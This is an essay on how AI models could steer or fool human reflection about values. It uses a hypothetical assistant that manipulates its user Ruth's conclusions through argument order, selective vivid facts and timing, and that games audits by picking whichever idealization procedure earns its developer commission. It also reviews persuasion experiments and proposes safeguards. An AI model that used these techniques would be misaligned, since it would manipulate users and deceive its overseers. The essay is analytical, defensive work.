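Excluding AI from the reflection protects the process from manipulation, but may also leave the deliberators ignorant. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, which might require concepts that humans don't yet have. A hypothetical Bob whose library predates AI companions would have to judge them from other people's descriptions, or by analogy with pets and pen friends. More time might not help him if he lacks the relevant experience.

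The discussion in *how is arc planning to use elk* takes a middle position, in which AI helps with ordinary moral deliberation without replacing it. If AI is to take part, people should decide when and how, instead of having to accept whatever competition between developers does to their values. Help is easier to admit when it can be checked. A deliberator can accept a mathematical proof from an AI he distrusts if a separate program checks it, although the AI may still influence him by choosing what to prove. He has no comparable check on its advice about whether a friendship with a chatbot is worth having.

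The latent-knowledge definition goes further, because its successors live alongside AI and can learn from it. But they also have a stake in their own future. Suppose one of them realizes the AI made a serious mistake years ago. If he says so, the AI may bring about a different future in which he would never exist, so he may say he is happy with how things went. If everyone favours their own future, the AI has little reason to do better. A designer could give it one by scoring it on how well it serves the people who actually come to exist, but the AI could then earn a high score by making them easy to please.

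## How an AI can steer real reflection

Nobody can observe hypothetical reflection, and a person who reflects without AI may never learn what she would need to know about living with it. Evaluators could avoid both problems by having real people reflect with an AI that helps them find facts, follow arguments and answer objections, and then asking them what they concluded. But the AI can also influence their conclusions, and it has a reason to do so if they are judging its conduct or if developers will train it on their answers.

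Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that gives away part of her income for her. It has sent all the money to clinics abroad and none to her brother, who has lost his job, and Ruth is torn about whether this was right. Evaluators decide to judge the assistant by what she wants after a month of careful thought. They let the assistant prepare her reading and answer her questions, and they check everything it tells her and find that it is all true.

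### What a truthful adviser still controls

The assistant has to choose which facts to show Ruth, because there are thousands of true statements about malaria and unemployment and she might read a hundred. If ninety of those are about the clinics, she will end the month with a detailed picture of the patients and a sketchy one of her brother's situation, even though everything she read was true.

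The AI also chooses which facts to make vivid. It could tell Ruth about one sick child by name and describe her brother as one of many unemployed men his age, or do the reverse. Carlsmith gives an example in which vividness seems to improve a decision. A man is about to buy a grand piano, although he knows the money could save several lives, and he would give the money away if he imagined those lives more vividly. But somebody could also help him imagine twenty years of evenings at the piano. Asking for "more vivid" reflection doesn't determine which of these he should imagine, or for how long.

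The company Ruth keeps also influences her views, so whoever chooses it has some control over them. A month of conversations with a nurse from one of the clinics would probably affect her differently from a month of dinners with her brother's children.

Finally, somebody has to decide when Ruth has thought enough. If she is evenly torn, her answer on a given evening may depend on her mood. Suppose that each evening she is equally likely to favour the clinics or her brother, whatever she thought the evening before. An assistant steering her towards the clinics could ask for her final decision on the first evening she favours them. It would get that answer within five evenings with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent, without having to change her mind.

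### Two true arguments, two settled values

An AI can also steer Ruth by choosing the order of the arguments, which is particularly hard to audit because she gets the same material either way. Both arguments are true. One is that the money would relieve far more suffering at the clinics than at home. The other is that her brother depends on her in a way no stranger does, and nobody else will help him.

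Suppose Ruth's view lies on a scale from 0, where she would give only to people close to her, to 100, where she would give only where the money does most good. She starts at 50. The first argument she hears moves her halfway to the end of the scale it supports. It also affects how she understands the second argument, which therefore moves her only a quarter of the way to the opposite end. She spends the rest of the month making her other judgements consistent with her new view. If she is above 50, she comes to see her remaining doubts as favouritism and settles at 90, but if she is below 50, she sees them as coldness and settles at 10.

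| Stage of the month | Clinics first | Brother first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| After the first argument | 75 | 25 |
| After the second argument | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| After making her judgements consistent | 90 | 10 |
| After hearing the second argument again | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| After thinking it over once more | 90 | 10 |

The last two rows matter because they make these values settled. Ruth can reconsider the argument she rejected, see why it is persuasive, and still return to the same values.

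More generally, let the first argument close a fraction *f* of the distance to its end of the scale, and let the second close a fraction *s*. If Ruth hears about the clinics first, the two arguments leave her at

50 × (1 + *f*) × (1 − *s*),

which is above 50 whenever *s* is less than *f*/(1 + *f*). With *f* at one half, the threshold is one third. Below it, the first argument wins. Above it, the last one does. The order makes no difference only if *s* is exactly at the threshold. The assistant doesn't need to know any of this, since it can try both orders on other users and see which works.

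A fact-checker would pass both versions of the month, and so would an auditor who checked that Ruth heard both sides in full. Asking Ruth wouldn't reveal the steering either. At 90, she approves of the payments to the clinics and remembers a fair briefing that included the case for her brother. At 10, she would have disapproved of the payments and remembered an equally fair briefing. Her approval is no better evidence than Bob's was after his conversion. The steering shows up only when the two orders are compared, and Ruth goes through just one of them.

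The numbers are only illustrative, and many people would reach some compromise whichever argument they heard first. The example requires only that some people, on some questions, could reach more than one stable conclusion.

### Insight and mind-hacking

Even a complete record of the month might not show whether the assistant had misled Ruth. If an orator convinces someone that two plus two is five, we can use arithmetic to show that something went wrong. On the view Carlsmith examines, values have no such independent standard, because idealized attitudes determine them. He asks how anyone could then tell insight from "mind-hacking".

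His example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and he doesn't normally avoid books. It may be brainwashing, or it may offer a more compelling vision of life, and he would certainly say the latter after reading it. A designer who leaves the novel out of the idealization protects the altruist's present values from something that might have improved them, but including it means accepting whatever changes the most powerful books make to people's values.

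Carlsmith considers treating persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This criterion correctly flags a pattern of pixels that could make its viewer believe anything. But it also casts doubt on attachments that few people would give up. For example, someone who loves her home town would probably have loved a different town if she had grown up there. The criterion also fails to flag the novel that turns readers into egoists, because the novel persuades them only through what it says.

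Ruth's case raises a further difficulty because the result depends on what counts as the persuasion. Each of her two arguments moves her because of its content, but the assistant's technique of putting the favoured argument first would have worked just as well for her brother. The criterion is more useful when applied to the technique, but then a good barrister, who can argue either side of most cases, seems to fail it too. People tolerate barristers because an opponent answers them and the judge knows whom they work for, and Ruth has neither protection.

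In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that whether a change in them is legitimate depends on how it comes about, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values develop. An AI should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so an assistant that kept Ruth away from every upsetting argument would also fail her.

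Ammann illustrates the distinction with people who all come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts until he comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. As with Ann and Beth, only the process differs. Ammann suggests that the difference is largely self-determination, because Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. A third person, Finley, had no view about jazz but came to love it after a recommender system suggested one video after another. Ammann finds this case ambiguous and presents self-determination as a starting point for a theory of legitimacy.

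This is probably a better test than the one about content, since it explains what is wrong with the cult without implying the same of home towns. Ruth's case is still difficult. She agreed to the month of reflection and could have stopped at any time, but that freedom is of little use to someone who doesn't know she is being steered, and the order of her reading would not have seemed to her a reason to stop. The novel reader's case is even harder, because he may know exactly what the book will do to him, open it anyway, and be free to put it down at any page.

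### Reflection as a target

The researcher Wei Dai has argued that an AI could corrupt people's values without meaning to. Machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary but produce badly wrong judgements, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are immune. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what someone most wants may in effect be searching for such inputs, and might come up with a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

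One reply is that people can stop and reason explicitly, which has worked well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in. Dai accepts that explicit reasoning might reach the right answer given enough time and friendly surroundings. But it can go wrong for long periods, and it presumably has adversarial examples too.

Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation, because attack looks easier than defence. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, but a defender has no comparable way to measure whether they have separated manipulation from useful discussion. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but this would greatly harm their moral development.

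Experiments show that the attacker's task can be straightforward. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading system then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale of agreement, matching a much larger commercial model. The training needed only ratings from before and after each conversation, whereas training a defender in the same way would require someone to label each change of mind as legitimate or not.

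The trials also tested different styles of persuasion. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those instructed to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

Concentrating on facts made some of the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But the false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that was not. A fact-checker that removed the false claims would therefore make Ruth better informed, but would probably leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

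*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled people in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated a policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

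AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and AI did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Participants were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

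This kind of persuasion looks suspect under the test about content. The 2025 trials used a politically balanced set of issues, and in the 2026 experiments accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. In other work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs, so the kind of conversation that might talk Bob out of such a belief could also have talked him into one. But a well-stocked library would fail the same test, and a person who changes her mind after learning thirty relevant facts has often done what she should.

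### From opinions to values

Most of these results concern opinions on an issue, which can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone who cares about poor families may turn against a tax after hearing that it hurts those families. Since the most successful persuaders supplied facts, or what looked like facts, much of the change may have been in people's beliefs about policies.

Most of the change also faded. In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. A single conversation therefore rarely seems to produce a settled opinion, let alone a settled value. An assistant that talks with someone every day might have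 a more lasting effect, but these trials did not test that.

Experiments on moral judgement come closer to Ruth's question. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a ban on harming one person to help others, and the other argued for whatever produces the best overall result. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one version a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards results.

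Each version strengthened the leaning it had argued for. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in that towards results. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas again, so they may have remembered their earlier decisions rather than changed their general outlook.

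A second study, with 274 people, asked about matters that the chatbots had not discussed. Participants rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory organ donation. Those who had talked with the rule-based version leaned more towards rules, and people who leaned that way were less willing to vote for any of the 11. Lyu and colleagues think this is because people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. The study estimated an indirect effect, through moral leanings, which is harder to establish than a simple difference between groups. The results-based version had no such effect on any policy. Still, the study is some evidence that a conversation about one moral question can affect answers to another, as we would expect if the conversation had changed people's values.

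In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to make the same people judge some acts more leniently and others more strictly. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Arguing for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Arguing for strictness raised the average from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation, but with so few participants, a replication would be welcome.

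They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, on the grounds that people found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement about a moral dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments. No human argued the same case in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether the AI was especially effective.

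### Order effects in people who should know better

The persuasion experiments did not vary the order of the arguments, but philosophers and psychologists have studied the effects of order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave moral dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to send it towards one person instead. In another, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a hiker into its path. Participants rated the action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

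People who considered the switch first rated flipping it 3.2 on average. Those who considered it second, after a dilemma about pushing or dropping someone into the boxcar's path, rated it 4.2, on the other side of neutral. Only 24 per cent rated flipping the switch and pushing the hiker equally when the switch came first, compared with 45 per cent when it came second. Philosophers were no less susceptible to the order. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent rated their two dilemmas equally in one order and 56 per cent in the other. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed these findings.

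Half of the participants also received instructions to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds to respond to the first dilemma, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants. Reflection made them less likely to rate the two dilemmas as equivalent, but it did not reduce the effect of order. Having held a stable opinion about such cases before the experiment did not reduce it either.

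This supports the first half of Ruth's example, in which the order of two considerations affects how she judges them, but it supports the second half much less. A minute and a half is very little time to reflect, and nobody followed these philosophers to see whether the two groups' judgements later converged. The evidence on general principles is also mixed. In a 2012 study, the order of the dilemmas affected how many philosophers accepted the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect (62 per cent against 46). In 2015 the difference disappeared (59 per cent against 62). Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are therefore good evidence that expertise and brief reflection don't remove order effects on particular judgements. It is still unknown whether order can determine what someone values after months of thought.

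### Safeguards and how they fail

The evaluators could give Ruth a second AI to argue for her brother. It would have reason to point out what the first one had left out, and might well notice that the clinics always came first. But one of the two would still have to speak last, which could give it an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), language models debated subjective questions, and the format favoured the second debater when they took turns. The models also argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior leanings. If both of Ruth's advisers are copies of one model, and that model leans towards the clinics, her brother gets the weaker advocate.

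An opponent can itself change someone's views. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own side of a political issue against an AI softened their views by 0.43 standard deviations more than people who wrote an essay without AI. This may be welcome when someone's view is too extreme. But if Ruth had started out rightly certain that she should help her brother, an opponent included only for balance might have talked her out of it. Two advisers can also miss the same thing. If both treat the question as a choice between the clinics and her brother, neither may mention that she could split the money.

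Limits on length and speed would help with part of the problem, because AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. But those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so an adviser working at human speed can also steer people's reflection.

Repeating the reflection with the arguments in a different order would directly expose the trick in Ruth's example, but Ruth can't unlearn what she has heard about the clinics. Evaluators would have to randomly assign similar people to different orders and compare their conclusions. This could show that order matters for people like Ruth, but not what she would have concluded if she had heard the arguments in a different order. Ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so evaluators could test only a sample. If the assistant wrote all ten, any slant it gave them would also be present in every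 order.

The evaluators could at least toss a coin to decide Ruth's order, so that the assistant doesn't choose it. The assistant then has nothing to gain from the order, but Ruth's considered values depend on the coin toss. If the groups do settle on different values, the evaluators have learned that the standard allows more than one answer, and they still need a way to choose.

At the least, it seems the assistant should tell Ruth that it benefits if she favours the clinics and that it presented them first. But the evidence on whether warnings protect people is discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias. Ruth may also not know how much to correct for the disclosure.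 If she discounts the case for the clinics too heavily, the disclosure has steered her away from them, and an assistant that could predict this could exploit it. A full log of what she read, and when, is probably more useful to outside evaluators, who can test other orders, than to Ruth.

Ruth could also spend part of the month without AI. The follow-ups suggest that a break lasting months would remove much of the effect of a single conversation about a policy. In the experiments with chatbots, two weeks did much less to reduce the effect on moral judgements. Time also weakens good influences, so Ruth might forget anything important the assistant had taught her about the clinics. In the worked example, a break makes things worse, because she spends it bringing her other judgements into line with a view she formed because of the order of the arguments, and she is already persuaded when she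 goes back to the assistant. Her friends may not be much of a check either, if they have spent the same weeks asking their own assistants what Ruth should do.

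## Choosing among idealizations that are equally defensible

Suppose Ruth's evaluators give up on the month of reflection because the assistant has too many ways to steer it. They instead judge the assistant by what Ruth would have concluded if she had reflected well, starting from Ruth as she was before she first used it. The assistant can't change that starting point, and it never discusses the question with her. But someone still has to define reflecting well, and more than one definition is reasonable. If the assistant can choose the definition, it can pick one that favors it and pass without changing anyone's mind.

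### Three procedures and one audit

The assistant's developer earns a commission on the money the assistant sends to the clinics. Before each payment, the assistant must name an idealization procedure and show what Ruth would decide under it. The evaluators accept any procedure that starts from Ruth as she was, uses only true information, covers both the clinics and her brother in full, and resembles a method that serious philosophers have defended. Three procedures meet these conditions.

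| Procedure | What Ruth would decide | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| She imagines a year of her brother's life and a year at a clinic as vividly as if she were there | All the money to her brother | 0 |
| She learns the facts, then resolves conflicts among her judgements by giving up as few as possible | 70 per cent to her brother, 30 per cent to the clinics | 3 |
| She learns the facts, then gives up every judgement that conflicts with the most general principle she accepts | All the money to the clinics | 10 |

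The verdicts are invented, but a real person could plausibly reach each of them. The assistant predicts all three correctly and submits the last. The auditor checks the starting point, the facts and the reasoning, finds nothing wrong, and approves the payment, but would also have approved it if the assistant had submitted either of the other verdicts.

In general, let *A* be the set of admissible procedures, *V*(*a*) the verdict of procedure *a*, and *u* the AI's payoff from a verdict. An AI that may choose its procedure gets

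max *u*(*V*(*a*)), taken over all *a* in *A*.

Adding a procedure to *A* can raise this maximum but never lower it. Evaluators who accept one more method as reasonable, perhaps out of fairness to people who reason differently, therefore weaken the audit or leave it unchanged. If each procedure had an independent one-in-ten chance of giving the verdict the AI wants, the chance that at least one did so would be 65 per cent with ten procedures and 88 per cent with twenty. Real procedures have a lot in common, so their verdicts would probably agree more often than this. But the number of procedures grows quickly with each detail left open. A designer who leaves five details open, with three reasonable options for each, admits 243 procedures.

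This is harder to detect than what happened to Bob. Ruth's values haven't changed, everything the assistant submitted is true, and each procedure is uninfluenceable on its own. The evaluators couldn't detect it from a log of her conversations. They would need a record of the procedures the assistant considered but didn't submit.

### Why nobody can read off what Ruth values

Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot that makes paperclips because its programmers wrote that goal into a particular slot in its design. One could make the robot far more intelligent and then check that the slot still contained the same goal. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. Ruth has a disorganized mix of habits, loyalties, principles and moods, and idealization is supposed to turn it into something that can serve the same function as the robot's goal. Nobody can test an idealization procedure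 by checking whether it preserved her values, because she has no definite list of values until some procedure has run.

An AI could not infer the list from Ruth's behaviour alone, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour is not enough to determine what an agent wants. They describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour, with all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent's policy, *π*, is what it would do in every situation, and an explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any reward function, some planner will fit. Ruth's weekly calls to her brother fit someone who loves him and plans sensibly, but also someone who wants to hurt him and always chooses the actions least likely to do so.

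The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one available. Take any explanation (*p*, *R*) that fits. It contains everything needed to compute *π*. A short additional piece of program can then define a new reward function, *R*(*π*), that rewards Ruth for doing exactly what *π* does, and pair it with a perfectly rational planner. If *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, then

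*K*(rational planner, *R*(*π*)) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on how complicated Ruth is. On this explanation she has never made a mistake. Similar constructions give a Ruth who wants nothing at all, and a Ruth who hates everything she does and is perfectly irrational.

The policy in this theorem covers everything Ruth would do or say in any circumstances, including what she would say after each of the three procedures. So even an AI that knew all of these answers would need a further assumption to tell which express her preferences and which are mistakes. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and sensible ones rule out a great deal. No evaluator would believe that Ruth hates her brother, for example. But sensible assumptions don't obviously settle the disagreement between the procedures in the table, because the last one treats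 Ruth's special concern for her brother as a bias, while the first treats detachment as what distorts her judgement.

### Full information is not a single procedure

More information seems the least controversial improvement, since nobody wants Fred to end up with the empty box. But philosophers who favour it differ on what it should include. As Sobel points out, Bernard Williams required only that the idealized person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no false beliefs about it and still not want any until she can imagine the taste.

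In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because having one experience can change what another would be like. To compare all the first kisses she might have, someone would have to experience many of them, but after one kiss, no other can be her first.

*Against utilitarianism*, an essay by Gwern, reconstructs Sobel's argument as a choice between two kinds of judge. One lives through the possible lives in sequence, so each life affects how she experiences the next. The other forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end, but may then judge a life very differently from how she judged it while living it. Sobel also suggested that the process might drive her insane, or leave her so contemptuous of her ordinary self that she would wish it dead. Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty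 in 1995. She argued, roughly, that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, so it is doubtful that one person could take in all the lives she might lead from a single point of view. A Ruth who had nursed at the clinics for twenty years and a Ruth who had raised her brother's children would each know a great deal that the actual Ruth doesn't, but neither could easily know what the other knows in the same way.

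Gwern replies that the argument assumes a judge who never errs, and that hardly any ethical theory could meet this requirement. An agent following almost any theory might have to decide what to do about a bomb that goes off if a certain computer program ever stops running, and for some programs nobody can work out whether they will stop. One commenter adds that a definition of "bald" is no worse because it leaves some cases undecided. If equally well-informed versions of a person rank two lives differently, perhaps neither life is better for her.

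These are good replies on behalf of a theory of well-being, which can allow some ties, but ties are more of a problem for an audit. If two options are tied for Ruth but not for the assistant, the assistant can choose the one it prefers, so it has a reason to look for ties and to interpret her preferences in ways that create them.

### Carlsmith's three ways to pick a procedure

Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate for a procedure that can be justified without appealing to the attitudes of the person it is applied to, because it prevents people from making mistakes about how to get what they want. Alfred, for example, tries to make his puppy happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. But most of the cases that make idealization attractive don't involve this kind of mistake. Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that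 it is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating enough to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. He has to give up one of these judgements, and he could know every fact about the suit and the children without learning which.

Carlsmith concludes from such cases that if people can't learn from facts about the world what to want for its own sake, they won't learn it by having all the facts. A designer can add further requirements, such as empathy or a calm state of mind, but somebody may ask why Ruth should decide when calm rather than when impassioned, and the answer will depend on what the designer cares about. The requirements therefore risk being arbitrary, and an AI that can choose among them will choose those that work to its advantage.

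The designer could instead defer to Ruth's actual attitudes and let her say how she wants to be idealized. This is appealing, and CEV similarly relies on what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". But Ruth may be as torn about procedures as she is about the money. Asking her to settle the matter by her favourite procedure would then be like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to hold a vote using the best one. Her answer might also depend on the weather or on which book she read last, so the assistant could influence it by choosing when to ask.

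We might give even a clear answer from Ruth too much authority. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes that she didn't. Most of us are glad when the wish wins, but both attitudes are Harriet's, and it isn't clear why an attitude about her desires should always prevail. If such attitudes always did, Ruth's wish to be consistent could erase her loyalty to her brother. On learning this, she might reasonably conclude that she had chosen the wrong procedure, but a rule that treats her choice as final doesn't allow for that mistake. Some people would even choose procedures that settled their beliefs before they had learned much.

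Asking which procedure an idealized Ruth would choose is circular, because we would first have to choose a procedure to idealize her. We could instead require a procedure to produce a person who endorses it, but that test is far too easy to pass. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could come to regard the brainwashing as an enlightenment. All three procedures in the table could pass too, since a Ruth who has given up favouring her brother will probably be grateful for the procedure that changed her. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and another ten have to approve every step, Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking.

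He concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless she grants it, and that such selves are better thought of as possible advisers. If he is right, an assistant overstates its case when it presents the last verdict in the table as what Ruth "really" values. Even if the assistant has predicted that verdict perfectly, it is only the opinion of one adviser, whom the assistant chose.

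### Choosing a procedure by its results

Most designers would probably compare some verdicts and keep the procedure that gave the most sensible ones. This is awkward, as Enoch's comparison with a watch in "Why Idealize?" (2005) shows. Designers can tell which verdicts are sensible only if they already have an independent standard to compare them with, like the correct time for a watch.

Enoch thinks this leaves anyone who grounds value in desire with a dilemma. Actual desires are the natural starting point, but they give hopeless answers in many cases. Idealized desires give better answers, but only because theorists adjusted the theory until it gave them. Giving the right answers is not enough to recommend a theory, because one could construct many theories that do so. Another critic, Arthur Ripstein, applied the point to the choice among procedures. He argued that there are so many possible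 constraints on how to idealize that nobody can choose between them without looking at the results, and judging the results requires an independent standard.

The organizers of Sobel's ice-cream tasting don't need to look at the results and can even run it double-blind, so that nobody involved can favour a flavour. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. Correcting the picture is therefore part of finding out what someone wants. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he returned to the complaint that theorists who base values on people's responses rarely let all of those responses count.

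Sobel's reply justifies correcting Ruth's misunderstandings, and it would exclude any procedure that misled her about the clinics. It doesn't settle whether she should give up as few judgements as possible or give up whatever conflicts with her principles, since she would still face that choice if she understood both options perfectly. The double-blind tasting is more useful here than the argument it supports. Its organizers can choose fair rules without a complete theory of taste because they don't know which flavour the rules will favour. The assistant lacks this safeguard because it predicts the verdict of every procedure before it picks one.

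### Latitude is different from uncertainty

Two of Yudkowsky's measures for extrapolated wishes, spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction), might expose the problem. In an example of muddle, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Idealization can reduce spread. For example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

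But these measures describe the result of one procedure at a time. Each procedure in Ruth's case gives a definite verdict, so each can have low spread, and each may leave her fully consistent. The assistant could truthfully report low spread and no muddle for a payment that the other two procedures would reject. An auditor has to compare the results of different procedures to detect latitude.

Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions of volition may lead to different stable endpoints. He suggests that CEV might survey the possible definitions and work out what extrapolated philosophers would think of them, in case one stands out. If none does, he isn't much troubled. He admits that the programmers' choices may shape the whole human future, but says that a bird chirping outside their window might too. He proposes to set the AI's random seeds by rolling thirteen dice.

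### Is latitude harmless if every verdict is acceptable?

This relaxed attitude is reasonable about birds and dice, which have no stake in the outcome, and it can be reasonable about an AI too. If Ruth would truly be content with any of the three verdicts, she loses little when her assistant picks the one that makes money for its developer.

The evaluators approved procedures rather than verdicts. They may have looked at a dozen verdicts and found them all acceptable, but their conditions allow thousands more. Suppose one procedure in a hundred leads to a verdict that Ruth would find appalling. Choosing a procedure at random carries a 1 per cent risk of that result, but an AI that benefits from the result will find that procedure and use it every time.

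An AI can also combine verdicts that are each acceptable into a result that no procedure supports. Suppose Ruth's assistant also manages her savings, and its developer earns a commission on whatever she spends.

| | Ruth's donations | Ruth's savings |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid imagination | To her brother | Spend them, because he will look after her when she is old |
| Most general principle | To the clinics | Keep them, because nobody else will look after her |
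| What the assistant does | To the clinics | Spend them |

The assistant uses the principle for Ruth's donations and vivid imagination for her savings. Each decision passes the audit, but together they leave her with no savings and a brother who has no particular reason to help her. Neither version of her would have accepted that. So the decisions need to be acceptable in combination, and checking them one at a time can't establish that.

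Equally defensible idealizations can still agree on some things, so the standard still has content. Carlsmith expects that almost none of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. An audit can rule out such conduct even if it can't help decide where Ruth's money should go.

### The hope that procedures converge

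Perhaps the three versions of Ruth disagree only because they stopped reflecting too early. With enough time, the one who imagined her brother's life would take the principle more seriously, the one who followed the principle would feel the loss of her brother, and they would reach the same view. If all admissible procedures eventually agreed, an AI could gain nothing by choosing among them.

Nobody has shown that equally defensible idealizations would converge if people reflected for long enough. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers persisted through a minute or two of reflection, and no experiment has followed people for anything like the time convergence might take. The result of extending reflection indefinitely could also depend on how it is extended, so many different procedures would have to lead to the same answer. That may well happen for some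 questions, such as whether to torture cats, but not for others.

An assistant that had to demonstrate convergence could also easily manufacture it by submitting twenty procedures that differed only in trivial ways, all of which would send the money to the clinics. The demonstration is good evidence only if the people who choose the procedures are trying to find disagreement. Even real convergence might have a bad cause. Carlsmith raises the exotic possibility of an idea so infectious that every version of him adopts it while becoming fully informed. They would all agree, but he might still have reason to think that something had gone wrong.

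Relying on reflection to converge is riskier for some people than for others. A person with only vague views about charity risks little by deferring to the conclusions they would reach on reflection. If Ruth were already certain that she must help her brother, she could lose something she cares about deeply by deferring to a process that turned out to have many possible outcomes.

### Taking the choice away from the AI

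The most direct remedy is to choose one procedure in advance. If the evaluators had already agreed to give up as few judgements as possible, the commission in Ruth's case would be 3, whatever the assistant preferred. But choosing early doesn't help if the developer makes the choice, because the developer can predict the commissions too. Someone with no stake in the verdicts should choose, preferably without knowing which procedure favours whom.

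The same procedure should also apply to all of a person's decisions and to all users. Otherwise, the assistant could use one procedure's verdict on Ruth's donations and another's on her savings. Suppose the three procedures would earn the developer commissions of 10, 3 and 0 from a second user. A developer who can choose a procedure separately for each user earns 20 in total, while one who must use the same procedure for both earns at most 10.

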